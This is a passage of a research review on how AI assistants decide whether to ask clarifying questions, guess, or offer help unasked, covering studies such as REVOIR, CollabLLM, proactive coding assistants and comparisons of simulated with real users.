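Researchers have since taken up parts of this proposal, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have independently replicated the Minecraft study. A few months after the study appeared, Ma and colleagues wrote that assistance games had not yet been applied to modern language-model agents. Their system, GOOD, tracks a user's goals during a conversation instead of training an assistant the way Laidlaw and colleagues suggest.

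Anca Dragan, who worked on the Minecraft study, also helped to develop an approach that avoids inferring a reward, described in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers argue that both imitation and training on an inferred reward often lead an assistant to finish tasks by itself when it should leave important decisions to the user. They fine-tuned a language model to increase the user's empowerment, using only existing text. In a user study, 18 participants preferred this model to a strong baseline 78% of the time (p = 0.015), and it made 38% fewer suggestions. The result suggests that a good assistant also has to stop when a decision belongs to the user, which matters less in Minecraft, where the user has already made every decision about the house.

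*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best possible result is computationally intractable in the repeated games it studies. Particular games may be much easier than the worst case, so the result doesn't limit what an assistant can achieve with houses. But because of it, researchers will probably have to keep testing large assistants by experiment.

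Newer building tasks are much smaller than the house-building game. In one from *MindZero* (2026), a simulated person wants to put together two blocks of particular colours, and the helper must think of possible goals itself while it watches. The score is how much faster the person finishes with help. The helper saves little time if it waits too long, and can lose a lot of time if it commits too early to the wrong blocks.

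The most direct reuse of the Minecraft method came from Gensyn, a company that builds a network for machine learning on many separate computers. Its *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a public Minecraft assistant based on the AssistanceZero set-up. The assistant started with only basic knowledge of the game's commands and trained on recordings of its user after each session. This could have shown whether an assistant improves as it learns from one real person, which the 16-person study didn't test. But the announcement contains no measurements of how much the assistant helped, and Gensyn no longer maintains BlockAssist, according to its *BlockAssist (Paused)*.

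## Language-model assistants: asking or acting on a guess

Someone who asks a chatbot who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* may mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The assistant can ask which one, or it can answer for the film it considers more likely and let the user correct it. CLIPS and other assistants that use the QMDP shortcut can't compare these options. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that makes this comparison before every message.

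### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat a conversation as an assistance game in which the hidden θ is what the user means, written as a sentence. The shared reward is the quality of the final result minus what the messages cost the user to read and write. In each round, a language model does most of the work:

1. It proposes possible intents (five in the question-answering tests).
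2. It scores how well each intent fits the conversation so far. REVOIR rescales these scores into weights that sum to one.
3. It drafts an answer and scores it against each intent. The weighted average, minus the cost of the answer, is the value of acting.
4. It writes several possible questions. For each one, it plays a user with each intent in turn, predicts the reply, updates the weights and drafts a new answer. The expected score of that answer, minus the cost of the question and the reply, is the value of asking.
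5. REVOIR takes the option with the higher value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that REVOIR gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.6 and the remake 0.4. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and a question with its reply costs the user 0.1. If the conversation ends with the assistant's answer, the two values are

acting: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

asking: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

REVOIR therefore asks. Now suppose the user can correct a wrong answer, also at a cost of 0.1, and the assistant can then try again. Asking is still worth 0.9, but acting is now worth

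0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96.

REVOIR assumes the user means the 1947 film and answers immediately. The user would have to answer a clarifying question every time, but has to correct a guess only in the 40% of cases where it is wrong.

This assumes that a wrong answer does the user no harm beyond the need to correct it. If that extra harm were greater than 0.15, asking would be better again. The harm is almost zero when the assistant names the wrong actor, but it could be large if the assistant deleted the wrong folder.

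### Value of information against information gain

Many earlier systems choose questions by expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty. In the film example, asking which version the user means would remove 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the assistant also thinks the user is equally likely to be asking for a quiz or out of curiosity. Asking about that would remove a full bit, so a system that maximises information gain would choose that question, even though its value of information is zero because the actor's name is the same either way.

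Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their method, REVOIR, maximises information gain if messages carry no penalty and the reward for a good answer is replaced by the logarithm of the probability the assistant assigns to the user's true intent. They used this result to build a closely matched method for comparison, REIGN, which uses the same probabilities and message penalties as REVOIR but rewards certainty instead of good answers.

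### Ambiguous questions

The first test used *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with several possible meanings and an answer for each meaning. A language model played the user and was given the intended meaning. Another language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The assistant's answer ended the conversation in one version, while in the other the user could correct the answer.

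The closest thing to a command-following baseline is direct answering, in which the model answers the question as worded without asking anything. ReAct, a common way of prompting language-model agents, has the model write a line of reasoning and then either ask or answer. The entropy-threshold method has the same kind of belief as REVOIR but keeps asking until it is certain enough. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with REVOIR and REIGN on their tightest word budgets. (Messages cost nothing up to the budget, and the cost then rises with length.)

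| Method | Questions, answer final | Score, answer final | Questions and corrections | Score with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | – | – |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REIGN (information gain) | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |

REVOIR scored about the same as ReAct but needed the user to clarify about half as often. The differences in score look small partly because the range is narrow. Even a model that had seen the correct answer and reworded it scored only 0.619.

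With this model, REVOIR scored lower than a version of ReAct that generates 20 responses at each step and takes a vote. On a looser budget, REVOIR reached 0.553 when the answer was final, asking 5.6 questions. The ReAct version scored 0.564 with as many questions, but used more than three times as much text. REVOIR's advantage is therefore mostly in reducing user effort. But it takes more computing than plain ReAct, using about four times as much text even on its tightest budget.

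With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct when the answer was final. The two methods that try to reduce uncertainty scored nearly as high, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

REVOIR also changed its behaviour when corrections were possible, as in the worked example. On its loosest budget, it needed 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, compared with 5.6 questions when corrections were not possible. On the tightest budget it also asked fewer questions, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly. ReAct asked more questions when corrections were possible, even though its prompt included a note that it could answer sooner and rely on the user's feedback.

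More reasoning didn't help ReAct decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, ReAct asked very few questions, and its scores improved little and unevenly. They found similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they have understood the question. All three models are small and cheap, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

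To the researchers' surprise, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers scored higher than any of the interactive methods, including REVOIR, when the model used more than minimal reasoning. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions. The scoring rules favoured such answers because they didn't penalise length. But a short list may be the best response to a factual question, since reading four names takes less effort than answering a clarifying question. An assistant can't cover several interpretations this way when it has to cook one breakfast or edit one file.

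The test also omits an obvious baseline, an assistant that always answers first and waits to be corrected. This assistant would need no calculation, and the worked example suggests it could do well when corrections take little effort. The direct answerer never received corrections, even in the version where the other assistants did.

### How far the simulated user matched people

No real users took part in these conversations. To check the simulation, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people from their university to read finished conversations, imagine that they had asked the original question, and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. They agreed with 64 of its 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users might therefore have made fewer corrections, though some of the rejected answers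 seemed fine but conflicted with the meaning the user was supposed to have in mind.

The readers also compared pairs of final answers. They had no preference in 39 of 96 comparisons, and in the other 57 they agreed with the automatic scores 41 times (72%, where chance would give 50%). Differences of one or two hundredths in the table are therefore weak evidence of which answers people would prefer.

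In another test, the simulated user sometimes gave unhelpful replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's scores held up, even though its internal model of the user didn't include such replies. REIGN's scores also held up, but ReAct's fell as the unhelpful replies became more frequent.

### Breakfast for a user with hidden preferences

The second test was a simulated kitchen from *ADAPT* (2025), where an assistant prepares breakfasts for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The test has eight tasks and 16 invented users. The score is the percentage of applicable preferences that the finished meal satisfies.

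*ADAPT* includes a questioner trained with Reflection-DPO. A teacher model that knows the user's preferences shows what it would do at each step. The student model then works out what it could have asked to arrive at the same action, and trains on those questions. A student that only copied the teacher's actions, without this reflection step, satisfied about 17% of preferences, because a teacher that already knows the answers never asks anything. An untrained model that asked no questions satisfied about 28%.

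The table shows results for the same underlying model, Llama-3.1-70B. The Reflection-DPO questioner trained on the "familiar" users but not the "new" ones.

| Assistant | Questions | Familiar users | New users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 2.3–2.4 | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| Reflection-DPO | 9.5–9.8 | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Always asks | 22 | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| REVOIR, no examples | 2.0–2.2 | 51.5% | 49.5% |
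| REVOIR, with examples | 2.0–2.1 | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Knows the preferences | 0 | 65.5% | 65.5% |

With examples of other people's preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 13 percentage points more of new users' preferences than the trained questioner did, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Its 58.8% for familiar users is less impressive, because the examples included those users' own preferences.

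REVOIR was also at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask at any point. Shah and colleagues criticised this restriction in their pie-baking example.

The rule for choosing between asking and acting doesn't explain the whole improvement. The results in the table come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference, such as "avoids dairy". Another version, which kept weights for six complete sets of preferences, used the same rule and asked about as many questions. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no more than ReAct. A list of likely preferences may also lead the cook to include things it would otherwise leave out, such as drinks or side dishes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't report a version that has the list but asks nothing, so it isn't clear how much of the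 gain came from the two questions.

### Good questions and poor use of the answers

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied the same choice in a version of the board game Battleship. A captain has to sink ships hidden on an 8 by 8 grid. On each turn, the captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the ships, with at most 15 questions and 40 shots. The game doesn't test goal inference, because the captain has to discover where the ships are rather than what the partner wants, but it does distinguish the ability to ask a good question from the ability to use the answer.

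Grand and colleagues added three aids to language models. The first chose the most informative of several questions. The second chose the shot most likely to hit, given all the answers so far. The third decided whether to ask or shoot, by asking only if

0.95 × (best chance of a hit after the answer) > (best chance of a hit now).

If the best shot has a 50% chance of hitting and a question should raise that to 60%, the captain asks, because 0.57 is more than 0.50. If the question would raise it only to 52%, the captain shoots.

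Llama-4-Scout, the weakest model tested, had a targeting score (F1) of 0.367 unaided and 0.764 with all three aids, which was higher than GPT-5's unaided 0.716. Better questions alone raised the scores of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o by less than 0.03. The weaker models got useful answers but couldn't use them to choose good shots. Similarly, the Minecraft builder sometimes placed blocks less accurately after being told how many to use.

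The weaker models also used up nearly all their questions, usually at the start of the game, and 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions could not have given it new information. GPT-5 and the 42 human players asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later. GPT-5 didn't benefit significantly from help with choosing questions or shots, which suggests that a strong model may already do much of this calculation.

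### Training for the whole conversation

REVOIR calculates the value of a question during the conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model to ask questions when they are likely to lead to better results later. This method is close to what Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for chat assistants, although it keeps no explicit belief about the user's goal.

During training, the model writes a possible reply, and another language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply earns the average reward of these simulated conversations:

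R = (task score) − min(λ × length, 1) + (engagement score).

Length is the amount of text in the conversation, and λ sets how much it matters. In one case, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote one that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. CollabLLM first asked about the details. A judge that scored single replies for helpfulness gave the finished-looking code a higher score, but the question earned a higher reward when the whole conversation was scored.

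The engagement score makes this reward different from that of an assistance game, which rewards asking only if it improves the result. Wu and colleagues had a language model judge engagement and give its highest rating to assistants that ask all the relevant questions. CollabLLM may therefore have learned to ask partly because asking was itself rewarded. On a separate set of questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer 28% of the unambiguous ones directly, compared with 10% for the original.

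With simulated users, CollabLLM solved 13.0% of coding problems and 16.5% of maths problems, compared with 9.3% and 11.0% for the original model, Llama-3.1-8B. Prompting the original model to ask questions raised its scores to 11.0% and 12.5%.

Wu and colleagues also ran a study with 201 real people, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. The original model is close to a command-following baseline. One participant praised it for doing exactly as asked, and another complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". People using CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those using the original model, and 56.9% of them rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% of those using the original model. People took longest with the model that was only prompted to ask questions, and one complained that it kept repeating the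 same ones. CollabLLM also sometimes asked for information it already had.

The rules of the study probably favoured an assistant that asks. Participants made notes before they started but were told to share them gradually. They also had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, even if they would normally have accepted the second draft and stopped. The time saving therefore applies to long conversations that start with little information, and might disappear in short ones.

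### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

A wrong guess can waste more time in programming than in conversation, because a coding agent may work for hours before the user sees the result. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested how agents handle missing important details by making the problem descriptions less complete in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. It measured separately whether agents noticed that something was missing, asked a well-aimed question and used the answer.

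Interaction improved performance by up to 74% over a baseline agent that had the same incomplete description but couldn't ask questions. The agents that asked got information that the baseline agent couldn't, so the result shows how much the missing details mattered and that agents could use them. It doesn't show that asking beats a good guess followed by a correction, because the baseline agent couldn't receive corrections either.

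Two benchmarks from June 2026 use longer exchanges. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) has agents solve problems from the same collection by talking with a simulated user over several turns. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) criticises tests that just hide a detail, because the agent only has to notice the gap and ask the user to fill it. In its 75 tasks, simulated developers have their own goals and personalities and can inspect the agent's work. New instructions arrive during the work, so the agent also has to revise its earlier code.

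## Programming and knowledge work: help offered unasked or on request

The coding agents in *Ambig-SWE* and *SWE-INTERACT* start work when a developer gives them a task. The command-following baseline in most of the experiments below also helps only when the user asks. A proactive assistant instead watches someone program or write, predicts what they need and offers it before they ask.

Some products already offer help unasked. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, cite GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, Gmail's Smart Compose, which finishes sentences, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which suggests follow-up actions during meetings. An early attempt was Microsoft's Office Assistant, often known as Clippy, which used people's actions in a Word document to guess what help they needed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, call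 the experience of using it "less than ideal".

### When an interruption is worth it

Harari and Amir credit Eric Horvitz with a classic principle for such software. In 1999 he argued that a system should consider its confidence, the user's goals and the cost of errors before it acts. A simple calculation shows how these fit together. Let p be the probability that the user wants the help now, b the benefit if they do, and c the cost of interrupting them if they don't. The expected value of interrupting is

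p × b − (1 − p) × c.

If staying silent is worth 0, the assistant should interrupt when

p > c / (b + c).

In an invented example, a useful suggestion about a bug would save a programmer 120 seconds, and an unwanted one would waste 20 seconds by breaking their concentration. Offering a suggestion saves time on average if the chance that it is useful is above 20 / 140, or about 0.14. The assistant should therefore sometimes offer a suggestion even when it will probably be unwanted.

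But this assumes that the programmer gets no help if the assistant stays silent. If they would have asked for the same help anyway, and typing the request takes 30 seconds, an unasked suggestion saves only those 30 seconds, and the threshold rises to 20 / 50 = 0.4. If there is a 50% chance they would have asked, the average benefit is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 120 = 75 seconds and the threshold is 0.21. Unasked help is therefore most valuable when people wouldn't think to ask for it.

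The threshold also depends on timing. If the programmer is concentrating hard and loses 60 seconds to an unwanted interruption instead of 20, the threshold for someone who would have asked anyway rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

The programming assistants below follow rules about when to offer help, such as when a program fails, and don't calculate p. A language model then predicts what help would be useful. The experiments test the rules and the predictions together.

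### More tests passed, but more interruptions

Chen and colleagues had 65 students write Python programs for 20 minutes with a proactive assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant that answered only when students typed a question, in random order. Each student used one of three versions of the proactive assistant.

The basic version of the assistant waited until the student had paused for 5 seconds, and left at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. It also responded immediately when a program produced an error. It showed three one-line summaries, which the student could open for details or ignore. The second version could also preview a change in the student's own code. The third, "persistent" version cut the 20-second gap to 5 seconds, showed five suggestions at a time and dropped some of the instructions that guided the model.

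| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed, compared with chat | Students who preferred it to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18.0% | 90% |
| With preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. The persistent version helped students pass more tests, but fewer than half wanted it, and some called it distracting or annoying. Measuring output alone would not have shown these objections. Ellis and colleagues likewise found that people preferred a model that made fewer suggestions.

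Students with the persistent version opened more suggestions per task than those with the basic version (9.5 compared with 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 compared with 3.1). They used about a fifth of the suggestions they opened, compared with about half for students with the basic version. These differences were not statistically significant, but they are what one would expect if the assistant's threshold for interrupting were too low, because a larger share of its interruptions would be unwanted.

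The baseline chat assistant had a serious disadvantage because it couldn't see the student's code. Students had to copy the relevant parts into the chat and describe the problem, while the proactive assistant read the code directly. One student called the chat "pretty useless" because it had no context. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from access to the code rather than from unasked help. The proactive versions also had a button for requesting suggestions, which students pressed about two or three times per task. A fairer baseline would be an assistant that can see the code but offers suggestions only when the student presses that button.

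The assistant probably also helped students with things they wouldn't have asked about. On tasks that involved building a larger program, 33.3% of the programs written with proactive help included tests, compared with 13.3% written with ordinary chat. The instructions told everyone to write tests, so the suggestions may have worked partly as reminders.

### Codellaborator and the feeling of control

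Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, found no such improvement in speed. Eighteen computer science students each did three Python tasks, using a different version of a GPT-4-based assistant for each. The baseline version responded only to messages and to comments in the code. The second version also offered help and edited code unasked. The third, Codellaborator, did the same but also showed the assistant's cursor moving through the file, with a label such as "Writing code...", and let students attach conversations to particular lines.

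Students finished 50 of the 54 tasks within the 30-minute limit. Tasks took an average of 16 minutes 46 seconds, with no significant difference between versions. The table gives students' average ratings from 1 to 7 and the time they needed to take in each response.

| Version | Felt disruptive | Aware of the assistant's actions | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request only | 1.56 | 6.56 | 34.5 |
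| Proactive | 4.61 | 4.17 | 19.8 |
| Proactive, with visible cursor and local chats | 3.78 | 5.44 | 18.7 |

Pu and colleagues conclude from the last column and students' comments that proactive help increased efficiency. But spending less time on each response may not save time overall if there are more responses to read. The statistical test also treats 857 interactions from 18 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Both proactive versions were significantly more disruptive than the baseline. The visible cursor and local chats seem to have reduced the disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.131).

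This baseline was probably stronger than the one in *Need Help?*, because students rated all three versions as highly aware of what they were doing. That could be one reason the two studies' performance results differ, though they also used different tasks and measures. Both used models that are now old, and newer ones may make better guesses.

The proactive versions interrupted 398 times. Students made use of the help or replied to it in 53.3% of cases and ignored or didn't notice it in 34.7%. The other 12.1% were disruptions, in which a student stopped to deal with the assistant's action and then dismissed or undid it. Suppose that a disruption costs 60 seconds and an ignored message 5 seconds. The average cost per interruption is then

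0.121 × 60 + 0.347 × 5 ≈ 9 seconds,

so each of the interruptions that students responded to would have to save about 17 seconds for the assistant to break even. They may not all have done so, since a reply doesn't mean the help was useful.

Some moments were much better than others for offering help. Students responded to 73.1% of offers made after a large paste and 66.7% of those made after they ran a program. They ignored about half the messages sent when they finished a block of code, many of which just acknowledged the work and asked whether the student needed anything else. The assistant also offered help after 30 seconds of inactivity, on the assumption that the student was stuck or had little to do. Students said they were often thinking hard at those moments and wanted to try to solve the problem before asking for help.

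Code comments were also ambiguous evidence of what a student wanted. Some students wrote comments as instructions to the assistant, but one described comments as "helpful little notes for myself". The rule that triggered help after a comment produced many useful responses, but it also caused disruptions because it didn't distinguish between these two purposes.

In interviews, six students worried about relying too much on the assistant and losing control. One felt they were "fighting against the AI", and another felt less ownership of the code as the assistant became more proactive. Others said they could still steer the work. Half the students came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they reviewed it. The survey also asked about control, but the ratings did not differ significantly between versions. The only significant differences were in disruption, awareness and whether the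 assistant felt more like a partner than a tool.

One student described turning GitHub Copilot off to focus and on again for inspiration. Another said they had learned to ignore most of its suggestions but used them for repetitive code.

### ProAIDE: five days in a working code editor

For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a feature called ProAIDE into Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains, where two of the researchers work. Fifteen professional developers used it on their own work projects for five days and completed the study's surveys. The usage records came from 18 computers, 8 of which were still active on the fifth day.

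ProAIDE suggested improvements to code quality after a developer committed code (saved a finished set of changes to the project's history), gave the editor's AI an unclear request, or declined an edit the AI had proposed. Each time, a small notice appeared, and the developer could open the suggestions, dismiss the notice or ignore it.

| Moment | Notices | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% |
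| After an unclear request | 35 | 46% |
| After a declined edit | 39 | 31% |

Developers may open a notice out of curiosity and then reject everything in it, so opening one doesn't necessarily mean that they wanted help. If it did, a threshold of 0.4 would allow interruptions after commits and unclear requests but not after declined edits. The difference between commits and unclear requests is too small to mean much with only 35 unclear requests.

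Developers dismissed 62% of the notices offering an alternative to an edit they had declined, and one compared the notices to advertising. These developers probably still had the problem that the edit was meant to solve, so the dismissals show that an assistant needs to infer more than an unmet goal. After a commit, by contrast, developers had finished a piece of work and were ready to review it. One described still being in the mindset of "wanting to submit good code".

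Kuo and colleagues also compared unasked suggestions with answers that developers requested from the same editor's AI. Developers accepted or copied an unasked suggestion an average of 45.4 seconds after it appeared, compared with 101.4 seconds for a requested one (p = .002). The researchers interpret this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand.

Other explanations are plausible. In the requested conversations, 42% of the suggestions were example snippets that developers had to adapt, compared with 15% in the unasked ones. Most of the unasked suggestions were patches that the editor could apply directly. Developers may also have requested help with harder problems. The measure covers only suggestions that developers accepted or copied, so it leaves out the time they spent reading and rejecting bad ones. The statistical test also fits the data poorly. It requires matched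 pairs, but there were 33 unasked conversations and 50 requested ones, so the researchers drew a random 33 from the larger group.

Two-thirds of the developers said the feature helped them finish tasks more quickly, but only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable. Kuo and colleagues didn't measure code quality or how much work developers completed, and nobody worked without the feature for comparison, so their records show when developers will look at unasked help but not whether it improves their work.

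### Predicting what real developers want

A well-timed offer is useful only if the assistant knows what to suggest. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this separately from timing in *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*. They recorded 1,246 experienced developers for three days as they worked on their own projects, collecting about 4.63 million actions such as edits, copied text and terminal commands. For each recording, they had a language model simulate a developer with the same background, using the same number and types of actions.

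The simulated developers mostly edited code and moved between files, while real developers spent much more of their time reading. Selecting text or moving the cursor made up about 40% of real developers' actions, and switching views another 13%. Their timing was uneven, with bursts of actions about a tenth of a second apart and pauses of tens of seconds, whereas simulated actions were typically about one second apart.

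The simulated developers also made few false starts. In one example, a simulated developer took seven steps to open a file, add code to retry a failed request, and write and run a test. A real developer fixing a crash in a login function took 16 steps, including opening two irrelevant files, undoing an edit and fixing the code again after a test failed. An assistant that has learned from simulated developers could easily mistake the irrelevant files for evidence of the developer's goal.

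Li and colleagues used the real recordings to test whether models could infer what a developer was trying to do. In one case, a developer copied a note about retrying failed requests, wrote a function to retry them, and then opened files containing code that makes requests. The correct prediction was that the developer wanted to use the new function in that code. Another language model judged whether each prediction matched the recorded intention.

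Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the seven models that saw only the actions. Its first prediction was right 13.57% of the time, and at least one of its five predictions was right 24.37% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 6.59% on its first prediction, but 35.57% when it could search the project's files first. The systems that could search used an average of 23 tool calls per prediction, which may be too slow for an assistant that has to respond during a short pause.

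If an interruption wastes 20 seconds, an assistant that is right 13.57% of the time must save 127 seconds with each correct suggestion to break even. At 35.57%, it must save 36 seconds. The test required a prediction in every case, and these calculations assume that the assistant interrupts with each one. An assistant that can recognise its uncertain predictions and withhold them could do better.

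The scores may also understate how often the models would be helpful. The developers hadn't stated their intentions at the time, so a language model inferred them from the recordings and two experts reviewed them. A suggestion can be useful without matching the inferred intention, such as by pointing out a bug the developer hasn't noticed. On the other hand, the researchers mainly kept cases with substantial edits or explicit requests to an AI, which may be easier to interpret than ordinary browsing.

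Li and colleagues also trained three small models on the recordings. Before training, Qwen-3-8B was right 2.53% of the time. Training on simulated developers alone lowered this to 1.97%, while training on real ones alone raised it to 5.84%. Training on simulated developers first and then real ones raised it the most, to 7.63%. The other two models showed the same pattern.

The researchers conclude that tests with simulated developers may exaggerate how well assistants predict intentions. Their evidence is indirect, because they compare their scores with published results from other benchmarks. Running the same models on both the real and the simulated recordings would measure the difference more clearly.

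### Writing and office work

Writers often know that they are stuck but can't say what would help. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for writing short stories that tries to work out what would help from typing pauses, deletions, cursor movements and the text itself. After a brief pause in typing, a language model infers whether the writer is setting goals, generating ideas, organising them, putting them into words, evaluating the text or revising it. The assistant then chooses up to three of 14 kinds of help and shows a small notification when suggestions are ready.

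In the first study, 11 people compared this assistant with one that required written prompts. Proactive help seemed to make it easier to explore and express ideas, but there were also problems with timing and control. In the second study, 10 people used two assistants that both offered help unasked. One used the writer's behaviour to infer what kind of work they were doing, while the other relied on the text alone. Writers engaged much more with the suggestions of the assistant that used their behaviour. Because both offered help unasked, this is more direct evidence for inferring what the user is doing than a comparison with an assistant that waits. However, the sample was small, and engagement doesn't show that the stories improved.

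*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes a one-week trial of assistants that writers could customise in advance. Writers felt the help was well timed when it matched what they were trying to do at that moment, much as developers felt about help offered after a commit.

The case for waiting to be asked is strongest when people care about the work being their own. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends giving writers suggestions only on request, because unasked ones can interrupt their concentration and make them feel managed. But writers then have to remember that help is available, and they may miss useful suggestions. In the paper's evaluation, writers felt less ownership of their text than when they wrote without AI, even though they had requested all the help. The evaluation didn't test unasked suggestions, so it doesn't show how much ownership waiting preserves.

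Harari and Amir tested whether unasked help can also make people feel less competent. In their first experiment, 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. They read that either a colleague or ChatGPT helped them, either at their request or through an unexpected offer. They then rated how much the help threatened their sense of competence and how willing they would be to accept it.

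| Helper | Threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, on request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, on request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Unasked help felt more threatening than requested help, whether it came from a colleague or ChatGPT. The difference was much smaller for ChatGPT, partly because even its requested help felt more threatening than a colleague's.

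The second experiment, with 571 workers, compared two kinds of unasked help from an imaginary PowerPoint assistant. The average threat rating was 2.93 when the assistant asked permission before starting and 2.84 when it had already drafted the presentation, which was not a significant difference. Help on request was rated 2.47. Asking permission therefore didn't remove the discomfort of an unexpected offer. It may still be useful, because developers who tried an early version of ProAIDE disliked the chat opening by itself, and a declined offer leaves nothing to undo.

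This kind of discomfort changes the calculation because users may feel it even when the suggestion is right. If every unasked offer carries an extra cost t, the assistant should interrupt only when

p > (c + t) / (b + c).

In the example where help saves 30 seconds and an interruption loses 20, a t equivalent to 10 seconds raises the threshold for interrupting from 0.4 to 0.6. If t is 30 or more, the assistant should never interrupt, however good its predictions are. The experiments can't provide a realistic value for t, because participants only imagined the help and never saw whether it was any good. The effect might fade with use, or be smaller for tasks in which people take less professional pride.

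Harari and Amir suggest letting people choose how proactive an assistant should be for each kind of task, and several students in *Need Help?* asked for such a setting. But people may not know what they will want. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports this problem in a study of when people want AI to draft their emails. An assistant can also adjust to what people do. When a student ignored an offer of help during a pause, Codellaborator waited 30 seconds longer before offering again, though Pu and colleagues didn't test how much this helped.

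## Simulated users and real users as judges

Li and colleagues found large differences between real and simulated developers, but most tests of language-model assistants still use simulated users, partly because they cost less. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people to have 909 conversations with chat assistants, which either tutored them in maths or helped them write a document. A maths conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with the researchers' best simulated student.

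Simulated users also make a test easier to repeat, because every assistant can face the same ones, whereas people vary a lot. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 85% of the time, and in 35% of cases only one of them reached the right answer. Finally, a simulated user has a written goal, so a program can check whether the assistant achieved it. Researchers have to ask real users about their goals or infer them.

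### Easier than real customers

In τ-bench, a widely used test, a language model normally plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and an AI agent uses the company's software to help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers instead and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

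The simulated customers gave more information at once than real ones did. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated customer opens with her full name, email address, order number and order date, while a real one just asks for help with a return "under Sarah". Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also used less accusatory language, and some were quicker to politely suggest another approach. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-playing instructions. One of these models sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

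Two habits of simulated users can distort a comparison between assistants as well as raise all their scores. If the user puts every detail in the first message, there is little left to infer, which helps an assistant that follows instructions literally. If the user answers any number of questions, an assistant that asks too many isn't penalised. A simulated user with both habits could bias the comparison towards either assistant.

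*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the language model that simulated the user changed agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

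### Whether the ranking holds

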